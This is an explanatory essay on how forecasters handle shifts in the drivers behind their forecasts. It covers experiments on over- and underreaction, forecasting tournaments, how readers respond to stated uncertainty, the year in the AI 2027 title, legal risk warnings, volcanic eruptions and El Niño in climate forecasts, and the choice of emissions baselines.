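In the third experiment, 50 participants predicted the colour of the next ball. They should have switched to predicting blue once the probability that the urn had changed passed 0.5. When the balls were uninformative and changes were rare, they switched when the correct probability averaged only 0.11. When the balls were informative and changes were frequent, they waited until it averaged 0.90. One informative ball can move the probability a long way, so even a perfect predictor who saw a blue ball on the first draw would switch at about 0.75. This partly explains the 0.90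 but not the 0.11.

Recent experiments have found the same pattern. Li, Massey and Wu (2025), in *Learning to detect change*, gave each of 240 students a single combination of urns and switching probability for 20 rounds, with feedback after each. Of 48 comparisons between pairs of combinations, 43 differed in the predicted direction, and 40 still did in the last four rounds, so practice helped only modestly. Most of the learning was with the most informative balls. Wang, Wu and Wu, in *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, found the pattern in 30 people who did the task in a brain scanner. The journal's editors noted that other habits, such as the way people report probabilities, could produce similar results.

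George Wu is an author of all three papers, so they are not fully independent. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011) came to a similar conclusion in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, using a different task where people forecast demand from past data. Their participants overreacted to forecast errors in stable settings and underreacted in unstable ones. The bias reduced accuracy more in the stable settings.

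This suggests that the town's forecaster will probably overreact to two low meter readings, which are a noisy signal in a place where the trend in demand rarely changes. A signed closure notice is a precise signal, so the forecaster will probably underreact to it, especially in an industry where factories often close. Applying results from urn experiments to factories is a large extrapolation, though, because the participants knew how often the system changed, while a real forecaster has to estimate that too.

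### Are small revisions a sign of skill?

Forecasting tournaments provide evidence of how people revise forecasts in response to real news. From 2011 to 2015, the Good Judgment Project recruited volunteers to estimate the probability of political and economic events in a contest run by a US intelligence research agency. The volunteers could revise their estimates at any time. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed 515 of these forecasters and 481 questions, which typically stayed open for about three months.

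The Brier score measures accuracy using the squared error of a probability. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst, and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question earns 0.5. Forecasters who made frequent, small revisions averaged 0.29, while those who made rare, large ones averaged 0.43. The average participant revised once per question, by 20 percentage points. "Superforecasters", the top 2% each season, later revised about four times per question, by 11 points each time.

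Atanasov and colleagues warn against concluding that forecasters should revise in small steps. Small revisions were mainly a sign that the first forecast had been good and needed little correction. When the researchers recalculated the scores as if everyone had made smaller revisions, errors rose by up to 4%. Revisions 20% to 30% larger would have reduced errors by about 0.3%. About two-thirds of participants would have done better on their final forecasts with larger revisions.

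How often people revised was unrelated to the accuracy of their first forecast, but it was the best predictor of the accuracy of their last one. People who revised often also logged in more and clicked on more news links, so part of their advantage probably came from having more information. People who often re-entered the same number were slightly less accurate.

These findings seem to conflict with those on company forecasts, where small adjustments did harm. Atanasov and colleagues offer two explanations. Tournament forecasters were revising their own earlier estimates, and may have judged how reliable those were better than company staff judged the reliability of software forecasts. Tournament forecasters also competed only on accuracy, while company forecasters may make small changes to look attentive.

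Neither result means that a forecaster should respond gradually to a signed closure. Most tournament questions depended on many small pieces of news, and according to the paper, its results may not apply where large shifts are common, as in clinical drug trials. Spreading the 24 GWh cut over four editions would produce the kind of predictable revisions that Nordhaus found.

### Why a consensus can move too little when its members move too much

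Many published forecasts are averages of a panel's answers, and an average can behave differently from the people in it. Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, studied this using forecasts by US professional economists. They estimated the equation

error = c + β × revision

where the revision is the change in the average forecast and the error is the eventual outcome minus the new average. If β is zero, the revision doesn't help predict the error. If it is positive, the outcome tends to lie further in the direction the panel has just moved, so the panel moved too little. For inflation, β was about 1.2. When the panel raised its forecast by one percentage point, inflation tended to come in another 1.2 points above the new forecast.

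Pedro Bordalo and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, applied the same equation to individual forecasts as well as to average forecasts. For individuals, β was typically negative, which means they had revised too far. The average forecasts still tended to move too little.

Both can be true because each forecaster sees only part of the evidence. Suppose inflation has changed by an unknown amount with a variance of 4, and each forecaster has a private estimate of the change, with a random error that has a variance of 6. Each forecaster would then do best to revise their forecast by 4 / (4 + 6), or 40%, of their estimated change. If everyone revises by 60% instead, each person overreacts, and β for individuals is (0.4 − 0.6) / 0.6 = −0.33.

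In a large panel the random errors cancel, so the average private estimate is almost exactly right. But the average forecast has moved only 60% of the way towards that estimate. The remaining 40% is still to come, so β for the panel is 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. The panel as a whole has underreacted to the combined evidence, which no single member could see.

The distinction matters when a driver shifts because the news is often public. If all the forecasters misjudge the same closure notice in the same way, averaging doesn't cancel the mistake. In the example, if everyone had the same error, β for the panel would also be −0.33. So the finding that averages usually move too little is not a good reason to push a panel's forecast further after a public announcement.

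### Do readers use the uncertainty they are given?

Some forecasters worry that readers will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, using five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read facts on topics such as migration and global warming. Some saw no statement of uncertainty, some saw a numerical range, and others read that the figure was uncertain and could be higher or lower.

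Readers noticed the uncertainty, but it only slightly reduced their trust in the numbers and the source, mostly when it was stated in words. This suggests that a forecaster can publish a range without losing much trust. A vague caveat gives readers less information and may reduce their trust more. However, the experiments used estimates of present facts, and they measured trust rather than decisions.

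In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012), Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc asked people to decide whether to pay for salting roads on a series of winter nights. Some saw only a forecast temperature, and others also saw the probability of freezing. Those who saw the probability made better decisions, trusted the forecast more, and were less affected by forecast errors.

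Readers can still misread a number they are shown. In *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users and the Impact of Visualizations*, Savelli and Joslyn (2013) showed people a range for the next day's high temperature. When the range appeared as a graphic, some people mistook its two ends for the day's high and low, even with a key beside it, and so read uncertainty about the high as a definite forecast of both temperatures.

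None of these experiments tested a caveat about a driver the forecast omits, such as "this figure excludes the factory closure". By analogy, their results suggest that it helps to give the size and probability of the effect in numbers. If the caveat said "the closure is 90% likely and would lower this figure by 24 GWh", the engineer could use those numbers much as Joslyn's participants used the probability of ice.

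### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

A widely read AI forecast shows that readers can give a headline more weight than the explanation. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. The introduction describes the scenario as the authors' "best guess" about what superhuman AI might look like. Some readers took 2027 to be the authors' median date.

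It was actually their *mode*, the single most likely year. The mode differs from the median when an event could come much later than expected but not much earlier. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and the remaining 45% to later years. The mode is 2027, but the forecaster sees only a 30% chance of the event by the end of that year. The median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%.

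Scott Alexander had explained this in a companion post, *Introducing AI 2027*, though it wasn't in the scenario's title. He wrote that while the group was working on the scenario, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for when AI starts to accelerate its own development had moved from 2027 to 2028. The group kept the story in 2027 because it was still his most likely year, and because it "would be annoying to change". Other members of the team had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case, with most of the probability on slower paths.

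In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario's front page "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they didn't know exactly when anyone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), that 2027 had been their most likely year for it at publication, and that their medians had been "somewhat longer". They also linked to their latest forecasts, which they have continued to revise.

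Alexander's post made a reasonable case for the choice. A scenario has to unfold on specific dates, and the most likely year is a natural one to pick. But a reader who knew only the title would also misjudge later revisions. If a forecaster's median moved from 2028 to 2030, someone who thought the old median was 2027 would count a three-year delay instead of two. Giving the median beside the title could have prevented much of this confusion.

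### When a warning describes something that has already happened

US law on company forecasts deals with a related problem, misleading caveats. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies a "safe harbour" from private lawsuits over many kinds of forecast that turn out wrong. A company can qualify by labelling the statement as forward-looking and adding "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could change the result. It also qualifies if the people suing can't prove that it knew the forecast was false.

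Courts have often held that a warning is not meaningful if the danger has already arrived. In a 1996 case about an older version of this defence, a federal judge in New York compared such a warning to one from a hiker who tells a companion to watch for a ditch when he knows the Grand Canyon is a foot away.

In 2018 Google found that a software fault had exposed private data from its social network, Google+, to outside developers. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors that its list of risks, which already included a general warning about possible security failures, had not materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, allowed shareholders to pursue claims that this statement had misled them.

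The Facebook case was similar. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that outsiders could misuse people's data. Shareholders alleged that the company already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had done so. The Ninth Circuit allowed part of their case to proceed in 2023. The Supreme Court heard arguments in November 2024 but dismissed the case later that month without ruling on the question, so the Ninth Circuit's decision stands but there is no nationwide rule. In both cases the court decided only that the shareholders' allegations were strong enough for the case to continue, not that the company had misled anyone.

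Facebook argued that readers understand a risk warning as a statement about the future, which doesn't imply that the event has never happened before. This argument is somewhat convincing for events that recur, since "a strike could reduce demand" doesn't suggest that the town has never had a strike. But readers infer more from "could" when the event is more specific, so "the factory could close" suggests that its owner has not yet decided to close it.

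The legal rule applies to companies' statements to investors, and a shareholder who sues must also prove that the error was important, that the company was at fault and that the error caused a loss. A public forecaster of electricity demand or AI progress usually has no such duty. The reasoning still applies, because a forecaster who knows that a driver has shifted but writes that it "may" shift gives readers a false probability.

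The legal standard is too low for a forecaster, though, because a company can correct a misleading warning by disclosing that the event has happened, without changing any forecast. If the town's forecaster writes "the factory has closed, and our figure of 122 GWh does not reflect this", the caveat is now accurate, but the engineer still has to work out the right number herself.

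## What do climate forecasters do when a volcano erupts or El Niño develops?

In June 1991 Mount Pinatubo, a volcano in the Philippines, sent about 18 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere, and the following year was markedly cooler worldwide. No climate forecast made in 1990 could have allowed for the eruption. El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years, also changes global temperature for a year or so, but forecasters can usually see it coming months ahead. When they forecast the next few years, they therefore include El Niño in the central forecast from the start but leave out eruptions until one happens.

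### How an eruption cools the surface

A large explosive eruption throws sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins 10 to 17 kilometres up. There the gas forms tiny droplets of sulphate, and winds spread them around the globe. The droplets reflect some sunlight back into space, so less warms the surface. Bilbao, Aubry and colleagues (2025) explain in *The sensitivity of EC-Earth3 decadal predictions to the choice of volcanic forcing* that this can last several years. The droplets stay in the stratosphere until the air carries them down into the lower atmosphere, where rain removes them within weeks.

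An eruption cools the surface temporarily, but the cooling outlasts the haze. In Bilbao and colleagues' simulations of Pinatubo, the planet absorbed significantly less energy for two years, but the difference in surface temperature remained statistically significant for up to six. The oceans lose heat while the haze is overhead and need years to regain it.

Rainfall changes too, because less water evaporates from a cooler surface. In *Effects of Mount Pinatubo volcanic eruption on the hydrological cycle as an analog of geoengineering*, Kevin Trenberth and Aiguo Dai (2007) found that rainfall over land and river flow fell markedly in the year from October 1991.

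James Hansen of NASA and three colleagues forecast Pinatubo's effect in January 1992, in *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption*. They didn't yet have good measurements of the volcano's haze, so they assumed it would be nearly twice as thick as the haze from El Chichón, a Mexican volcano that erupted in 1982. Their climate model then gave a cooling of about 0.5 °C, peaking in late 1992, followed by a return to record warmth later in the decade. They expected the haze to outweigh the warming from an El Niño that was developing at the time, but warned that the El Niño could delay the coldest point until 1993.

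The forecast did well. Most estimates put the actual peak cooling between 0.3 and 0.5 °C, depending partly on the adjustment for the El Niño. Temperatures were lowest in 1992 and 1993, and then 1997 and 1998 each set a record high. An unrevised forecast from 1990 would have been wrong about the next few years but roughly right about the end of the decade.

### Why annual forecasts leave eruptions out

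The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, publishes a forecast for the next few years based on models from centres around the world. The centres typically start these models once a year, late in the year before publication, from the observed state of the ocean and atmosphere. Merryfield, Sospedra-Alfonso and colleagues note in *Decadal Prediction Volcanic Response Readiness Exercise (VolRes-RE)*, their plan for rehearsing the response to an eruption, that these forecasts don't account for a later major eruption, which could largely invalidate them.

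Leaving out future eruptions makes little difference to the central forecast. Suppose an eruption like Pinatubo has a 3% chance of happening in any year and would make the next year 0.5 °C cooler. Including that chance would lower the forecast by only 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015 °C. Once the eruption has happened, the forecaster has to lower the forecast by 0.5 °C if it left eruptions out, or by 0.485 °C if it included them.

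The omission matters more for probabilities that cover several years. At 3% a year, the chance of at least one such eruption in five years is 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14%. WMO's *New report suggests more global temperature records ahead* (2026) gave an 86% chance that at least one year from 2026 to 2030 would be warmer than 2024, the warmest on record. If an eruption would reduce that chance to 50%, a forecast that allowed for eruptions would be 0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.50, or about 81%. The 50% is invented, but the example shows that the 86% applies only if no major volcano erupts.

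Faust and Leeper might still call the 86% unconditional, since "no eruption" is the forecaster's best guess for any given year. But a large eruption would change the forecast a great deal, and Timmreck, Bittner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a hypothetical Mt. Agung like eruption*, describe the possibility of one as the greatest uncertainty about the climate over the next few years. The published range therefore excludes one of the main causes of a cold year, which matters to readers who need to plan for one.

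### A rehearsal for the next Pinatubo

Mount Agung, in Bali, had a large eruption in 1963 and became active again in 2017. No eruption large enough to change the climate followed in 2017, but the threat of one prompted Müller and Smith (2018) to write *Guidelines for climate forecasts after sudden volcanic eruption*, which sets out how forecasting centres should respond. *Decadal Prediction Centers Prepare for a Major Volcanic Eruption* (Sospedra-Alfonso, Merryfield and colleagues, 2024) describes how eight centres later rehearsed the procedure.

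The organisers invented an eruption in southern Mexico in April 2022. In their slides, *SPARC/DCPP Volcanic Response Readiness Exercise*, Merryfield, Sospedra-Alfonso and colleagues (2023) put its output at 16 million tonnes of sulphur, about twice Pinatubo's, with most of the effect in the Northern Hemisphere. Twice the sulphur would probably cause less than twice the cooling, because a thicker cloud forms larger droplets, which reflect less sunlight per tonne and fall out of the stratosphere sooner.

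The centres then had to convert the mass of sulphur into input for their models. Most forecasting models don't simulate how the droplets form and spread, so they need a table of how strongly the haze absorbs and scatters light in each month, at each latitude and height. A program called Easy Volcanic Aerosol (EVA) produces this table from a few facts about the eruption, including its date and the mass of sulphur.

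Finally, the centres reran their forecasts for 2022 to 2026 with the haze included. The 2018 guidelines ask for at least ten runs of each forecast from slightly different starting conditions, because ordinary variations in the climate can hide an eruption's effects in a single run. The centres reported temperature, rainfall and air pressure for every month, and could try two methods of revising the original forecast:

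1. Go back to the original starting date, around the end of 2021, and repeat the forecast with the eruption included. The new version replaces the old one.
2. Start two forecasts just before the eruption, at the beginning of April 2022, one with the eruption and one without. Add the difference between them to the original forecast.

Suppose a centre originally forecast a global temperature of 1.20 °C above the pre-industrial level for 2023. Under the first method, a rerun might give 0.75 °C, which becomes the new forecast. Under the second, the April runs might give 1.30 °C without the eruption and 0.80 °C with it. Adding the difference of −0.50 °C to the original forecast gives a revised forecast of 0.70 °C.

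The first method, rerunning the forecast from its usual starting date, makes it easier to correct the model's own errors. Climate models tend to drift away from the real climate as they run. Centres measure this drift by forecasting past years and comparing the results with what happened. Because the drift can depend on the time of year when the run begins, a rerun from the usual date can reuse the existing correction, but a centre that starts in April instead usually has no forecasts of past years that also start in April.

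The second method largely avoids the problem, because both April runs should drift similarly and the drift cancels when the centre subtracts one from the other. It also uses the state of the ocean just before the eruption, which may affect how the climate responds. But it requires two new forecasts instead of one. Müller and Smith prioritised using the original starting date because that is closest to normal practice.

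Neither method fully updates the forecast for changes in the ocean since the original start date. In the example, the April run without an eruption was 0.10 °C warmer than the original forecast, and the second method discards that difference. Readers can then see how much of the revision is due to the eruption. The same separation would have kept the town's forecaster from counting the factory closure twice. But the revised forecast leaves out several months of useful observations until the next annual edition.

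### What the rehearsal revealed about being ready

Some of the problems Merryfield and colleagues list were mundane errors in the input files and in running models from an unusual starting date, which the centres could fix without the pressure of a real eruption. The US National Center for Atmospheric Research and an Italian centre couldn't take part because their models represent volcanic droplets in a way that EVA doesn't support. The organisers also expected more difficulty at centres that use a model developed elsewhere, since their staff may not know how it handles volcanic haze.

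Speed also matters, because the cooling is already developing while the centres work. The organisers' plan allowed about six weeks to add the eruption and run the forecasts, then up to two months to collect the results, so a real response at that speed would take about three months. Pinatubo's cooling peaked more than a year after the eruption, so after a similar eruption readers would still have most of a year's notice before the peak.

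The haze can be estimated quickly. Researchers produced a first estimate within a week of the 2019 eruption of Raikoke, a volcano in the Kuril Islands north of Japan, according to Bilbao and colleagues. A forecaster could publish a provisional warning based on such an estimate and replace the warning when the reruns are ready.

The guidelines set no minimum eruption size for the centres to act. Instead, the panel that coordinates multi-year climate prediction decides, working with the group that estimates volcanic emissions. This avoids demanding reruns for minor eruptions, but readers can't tell from the guidelines whether a particular eruption will lead to a new forecast. A published minimum for the amount of sulphur emitted would make that clear, even if the panel could override it.

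### How accurate does the estimate of the haze have to be?

A forecaster who reruns a model soon after an eruption has to use rough early data. Bilbao and colleagues tested how much this matters using the eruptions of Agung in 1963, El Chichón in 1982 and Pinatubo. They started a forecasting model in the November before each eruption and ran it ten times with no haze and ten times with a careful later reconstruction of the haze. They then repeated the runs with haze estimated by EVA and by EVA_H, a newer version that also uses the height the gas reached.

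For Agung and El Chichón, the two programs gave a peak haze roughly 20% to 40% thinner than in the reconstruction. For Pinatubo, EVA's peak was about right and EVA_H's was 14% too low. Most of the EVA_H shortfall disappeared when the researchers included other eruptions, especially that of Cerro Hudson in Chile, which released another 4 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide in August 1991. EVA's good result for Pinatubo is weaker evidence of its accuracy because its developers tuned the program to data from that eruption.

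These errors made little difference to forecasts of global surface temperature. Bilbao and colleagues could not distinguish the forecasts made with the three versions of the haze, although with ten runs of each they could have detected only fairly large differences. Including any version brought the forecast closer to the observed global temperature than leaving the haze out, most clearly for Pinatubo. So a forecaster who is unsure whether the haze estimate is 15% too low should still revise the central forecast, because ignoring the eruption assumes there is no haze at all, which is a larger error.

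Regional forecasts are harder because the haze can be thicker in one hemisphere, as it was in the Southern Hemisphere after Agung and the Northern after El Chichón. EVA_H has no setting for this difference. EVA can include it if someone supplies it, but after a tropical eruption scientists have to watch the cloud for some time before they know where it is going. Even with the difference supplied, EVA's simulated haze was about 40% too thin in the south after Agung and about 70% too thin in the north after El Chichón.

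There is also evidence that including an eruption can make a regional forecast worse. Down To Earth's *The model that excluded volcanic eruptions got its prediction right* reports on research by Xian Wu and colleagues (2023), who found this for the tropical Pacific and attributed it to faults in how models represent the effects of eruptions. This is a stronger objection to a rerun than uncertainty about the amount of haze, since better satellite data would not correct a model that gets the effects of a known eruption wrong.

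Bilbao and colleagues found something similar for the Pinatubo eruption. Their runs without haze were closer to the observations in parts of the tropical Pacific, but they think this happened by accident. The real ocean was warm because of an El Niño that the model had not predicted well, while the model's ocean was warm because it lacked the haze, so the two errors partly cancelled. A centre could reasonably use a rerun to lower its global forecast while giving less weight to the rerun's Pacific results.

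### Why the most explosive eruption barely mattered

In January 2022 Hunga, an underwater volcano in Tonga, produced the most explosive eruption since satellite observations began. It released only about half a million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, about one thirty-fifth as much as Pinatubo. But it also sent an enormous amount of seawater into the stratosphere as vapour, which traps heat.

Scientists therefore couldn't be sure at first whether the eruption would warm or cool the surface. Stuart Jenkins and colleagues (2023), in *Tonga eruption increases chance of temporary surface temperature anomaly above 1.5 °C*, calculated that the water vapour would warm it slightly. But a later assessment by 159 scientists for the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) found that the surface had cooled by about 0.05 °C, too little to distinguish from natural variation. The eruption had increased the water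 vapour in the stratosphere by about 10%, and the extra vapour was still there in 2025, but the assessment concluded that it didn't cause the record temperatures of 2023 and 2024.

A cooling of 0.05 °C is about a tenth of the effect that Hansen's group forecast for Pinatubo. Global temperature commonly varies by 0.1 °C or more from year to year for other reasons, so a caveat was enough. The amount of sulphur that reaches the stratosphere is a much better guide to whether the central forecast needs to change than the force of the explosion or the amount of news coverage. A forecaster who used either of those would have ranked Hunga far too high.

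### El Niño is already in the forecast

During an El Niño, the winds that normally push warm surface water towards the western Pacific weaken, and the warm water spreads east. The ocean releases more heat into the air, which typically raises global temperature by 0.1 to 0.2 °C for about a year. The opposite phase, La Niña, lowers it. Both develop within the ocean and atmosphere, and warm water often builds up below the surface months before an El Niño warms the surface. A model that starts from ocean observations can therefore produce an El Niño without the forecaster adding one. It can't predict a volcanic eruption, because volcanoes are outside the model and ocean data don't show when one will erupt.

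The forecasts for 2026 show how quickly the outlook can change. Meteorological Technology International's *WMO predicts borderline La Niña conditions* reported in December 2025 that WMO considered an El Niño unlikely over the following months. By February, WMO (2026) gave it a 40% chance for May to July. WMO's *Global Seasonal Climate Update for May-June-July 2026* (2026), published in April, reported that nearly all the models predicted an El Niño by May. Briefly News' *Record El Niño Nears Its Peak* (2026) describes the later forecasts.

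| Date of WMO outlook | Forecast |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | El Niño unlikely through April 2026 |
| February 2026 | 10% chance for March–May, rising to 40% for May–July |
| April 2026 | Nearly all models show El Niño by May |
| July 2026 | El Niño will strengthen in the second half of the year |
| October 2026 | El Niño almost certain to last through February 2027, with record Pacific temperatures |
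| December 2026 | 90% chance that it continues in February–April 2027, and 80% in March–May |

Most of these outlooks cover different months, so the rows aren't a series of revisions to one number. The clearest comparison is the May to July forecast, which went from a 40% chance to near certainty in about ten weeks. That was a large change for a time of year when El Niño is especially hard to predict. The Pacific often shifts from one state to another during the northern spring, and forecasters call the resulting difficulty the spring predictability barrier.

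If an event happens, its probability has to rise to 100% eventually, so the steady rise doesn't mean that WMO revised too slowly, the way the forecasters in Nordhaus's tests did. A fair test would also include the years when forecasters gave El Niño a 40% chance and it didn't arrive.

WMO's December 2026 outlook makes El Niño part of the main forecast rather than a side scenario. According to The Straits Times' *Supersized El Nino to persist into 2027, prolonging extreme weather risk* (2026), WMO called it the strongest since modern records began in 1950 and expected it to add to global warming in 2027. ETV Bharat's *First Half Of 2027 May Be Hotter And Drier* (2026) reports that WMO expected the central and eastern Pacific to be 3.7 °C warmer than normal in December, 3.8 °C in January and 3.4 °C in February. The head of the agency urged governments to allow for El Niño in their budgets for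 the coming year.

The longer forecast also includes El Niño. In May, WMO's *Global Annual to Decadal Climate Update 2026-2035* (2026), which Britain's Met Office produced, predicted that each year from 2026 to 2030 would be between 1.3 and 1.9 °C warmer than the 1850–1900 average. According to Climate Centre's *Predicted El Niño increases chance of 2027 being next record-breaking warm year* (2026), El Niño made 2027 more likely to be the next record warm year.

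Someone who read about the strong El Niño in December and added 0.2 °C to the May forecast would therefore count part of its warming twice. But the May forecast probably didn't include all of that warming. If its model runs started around the end of 2025, as is usual, they had no observations of how strong the event became during 2026. Suppose their average included 0.10 °C of warming from El Niño in 2027, and the latest observations imply 0.18 °C. The forecaster should add only the remaining 0.08 °C, or wait for the next annual forecast if the difference wouldn't affect anyone's decisions.

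### When should a forecast include eruptions in advance?

A five-year forecast can leave out major volcanic eruptions until one happens, because they are unlikely in any one year, nobody can predict their dates, and scientists can estimate their effects soon enough afterwards to be useful. The original forecast should include a caveat giving the chance of such an eruption and the likely size of the cooling. If an eruption releases enough sulphur to matter, the forecaster should rerun the forecast and replace the headline figure.

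A forecaster looking a century ahead should expect at least one large volcanic eruption. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in its Sixth Assessment Report (2021), considered it likely that at least one large explosive eruption would occur in the twenty-first century. If the annual chance is 3%, the probability of no such eruption in 80 years is only about 9%. No one can predict which years will have eruptions, so the forecaster needs a way to include them that reflects this uncertainty.

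One option is to spread the average effect of past eruptions evenly over the future. The IPCC's main climate projections did roughly this by assuming a constant background haze based on the historical average. This gives a reasonable central estimate if the future resembles the period used for the average. But the constant haze, like the town's average demand of 110 GWh, is an average that would not actually occur. The actual future will have clear years interrupted by a few years of thick haze, so the method leaves out the sudden cold periods.

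The other is to run the model with many possible sequences of eruptions. Ingo Bethke and colleagues did this in *Potential volcanic impacts on future climate variability* (2017). They used ice cores, which preserve sulphate from past eruptions, to decide how often eruptions of different sizes should occur. They then ran a climate model from 2006 to 2099 in three sets of 60 runs, all with the same scenario for greenhouse gas emissions (Bethke, *Assessment of sensitivity to plausible volcanic futures*, 2024). One set had no volcanic haze, another had a constant average amount, and in the third each run had a different sequence of eruptions.

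Decades of global cooling were about 50% more common with the eruptions than without them. A planner who needs to know how cold a decade might be would want those 60 futures rather than their average. But Bethke and colleagues concluded that eruptions were unlikely to counteract long-term warming. Each eruption's effect faded, while greenhouse gases continued to build up.

One eruption changes the long-term trend very little, as a rough calculation shows. If it cools the world by 0.5 °C in the first year and the effect halves every year after that, the yearly amounts add up to about 1 °C, which lowers a 20-year average by 0.05 °C. The IPCC's best estimate for 2081–2100 in its intermediate emissions scenario was 2.7 °C of warming, also as a 20-year average. Even an eruption at the start of that period would reduce the figure by only about 2%, and one in the 2030s would have almost no effect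 on it.

The IPCC added a caveat about individual eruptions instead of changing its long-term outlook for each possible one. It said that a large eruption would reduce global temperature and rainfall for one to three years, temporarily masking part of human-caused warming. It also specified that its estimate of warming reaching 1.5 °C in the early 2030s assumed no major eruption, because a few cool years could shift a date that near. They would have little effect on the figure for 2100. Only a lasting change, such as much more frequent eruptions or a different emissions path, would substantially alter a century-long forecast.

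## What do official forecasters do when the policies they assume are changed?

Some of the drivers behind a forecast are government decisions, such as how heavily to tax imports, whether to subsidise wind farms and how many immigrants to admit. Official forecasters usually handle these with a *baseline rule*, which sets out in advance which policies to assume. One common rule is to count only laws already in force. Another is to add plans that ministers have announced, and a third is to use the forecaster's best guess about future policy. The resulting forecast is called the *baseline*, and it is usually the figure the news reports.

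In 2025 the US government changed its climate, energy, trade, tax and immigration policies within a few months. Several forecasters therefore had to decide, at about the same time, whether their rule for choosing which policies to assume still produced a useful headline forecast.

### When "business as usual" meant the worst case

Researchers have to give a climate model a path for greenhouse gases before it can project temperature. They start from assumptions about population, economic growth, energy use and policy, work out the emissions that would follow, and estimate how much of the gas would stay in the air. The projected temperature is conditional on that path.

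In the 2010s most climate modellers used four paths called Representative Concentration Pathways, or RCPs, each named for the extra heating in 2100 in watts per square metre. RCP2.6 is the lowest and RCP8.5 the highest. RCP8.5 combines high population and coal use with no climate policy. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report estimates about 4.4 °C of warming by 2081–2100 under the successor to RCP8.5, compared with 2.7 °C under the intermediate scenario.

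Many later studies called RCP8.5 "business as usual". Its creators had given it no probability, but readers would reasonably take that label to mean the most likely outcome. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to this label in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020) because RCP8.5 required a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, while existing policies pointed to about 3 °C of warming. They wanted researchers to label it an unlikely worst case and to study the intermediate scenarios as well.

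Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues disagreed in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020). They found that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of RCP8.5, and argued that RCP8.5 was also the best match to current policies until mid-century. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on very uncertain estimates of land-use emissions, and that fossil fuel emissions were already falling below those in RCP8.5. Schwalm and colleagues answered that warming depends on total carbon dioxide, whatever its source.

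That is correct, but 15 years of emissions can't show which pathway the world is on. The next closest match in Schwalm's comparison was RCP2.6, the pathway with the deepest cuts, which was only about 7% too low. Two pathways that end more than 2 °C apart therefore both fitted the past fairly well. The dispute was about the later decades, and the evidence since 2020 favours Hausfather and Peters on those. Global emissions have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, compared with 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that solar capacity has grown seven times faster than scenarios projected in 2015. Coal use could still rise, but a fivefold increase now looks very unlikely.

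RCP8.5 has legitimate uses. Its high greenhouse gas concentrations make a climate model's response easier to distinguish from natural variation, and warming could exceed the central estimate for any emissions path if forests and soils absorb less carbon than expected. A study of what happens at 4 °C is still worth doing, provided it doesn't present 4 °C as the expected result of doing nothing new.

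The scenarios for the next round of climate models drop both ends of the old range. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed them, judged that emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's successor had become implausible because of cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent emissions. Their new top scenario is lower, and one of the middle scenarios roughly follows current policies. The old low-end pathways had assumed cuts that never happened. *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a UN summary reprinted on the blog Desdemona Despair, describes replacement pathways in which the cuts start in 2025. The new design came about five years after Hausfather and Peters's article. Such delays are hard to avoid when dozens of modelling centres have to run the same scenarios, though a scenario's label can be changed without running the models again.

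### The US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes figures that come closer to a forecast. Each year it estimates how much the world will warm this century if governments continue their current policies and, separately, if they carry out their pledges under the 2015 Paris Agreement. Each headline figure is the level that warming has a 66% chance of staying below, which is higher than the median.

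The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it was leaving the Paris Agreement, and its withdrawal took effect a year later. UNEP published its 2025 report between those dates and used different rules for its current-policy and pledge figures, according to *UNEP*, Tandon and Keating's (2025) article for the news site Carbon Brief. UNEP based the current-policy figure on policies that countries had adopted by November 2024, but added the rollbacks that the US had announced by September 2025. It kept the US pledge in the pledge figure because the country was still formally a member.

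UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) put warming at 2.8 °C under current policies and at 2.3 to 2.5 °C under the pledges. The lower end includes pledges that depend on outside support. All these figures were 0.3 °C lower than the year before. UNEP attributed a third of the drop to changes in its methods and said that removing the US pledge would cancel another 0.1 °C.

This caveat gives the size of the effect, so a reader can add 0.1 °C and get 2.4 to 2.6 °C. The adjustment is small compared with the uncertainty in any estimate of warming by 2100, so a caveat was enough for that purpose. But most coverage of these reports is about the change since the previous year, for which 0.1 °C matters a great deal. Of the 0.3 °C improvement, 0.1 °C came from new methods and another 0.1 °C was about to be lost, which left 0.1 °C for what governments had done.

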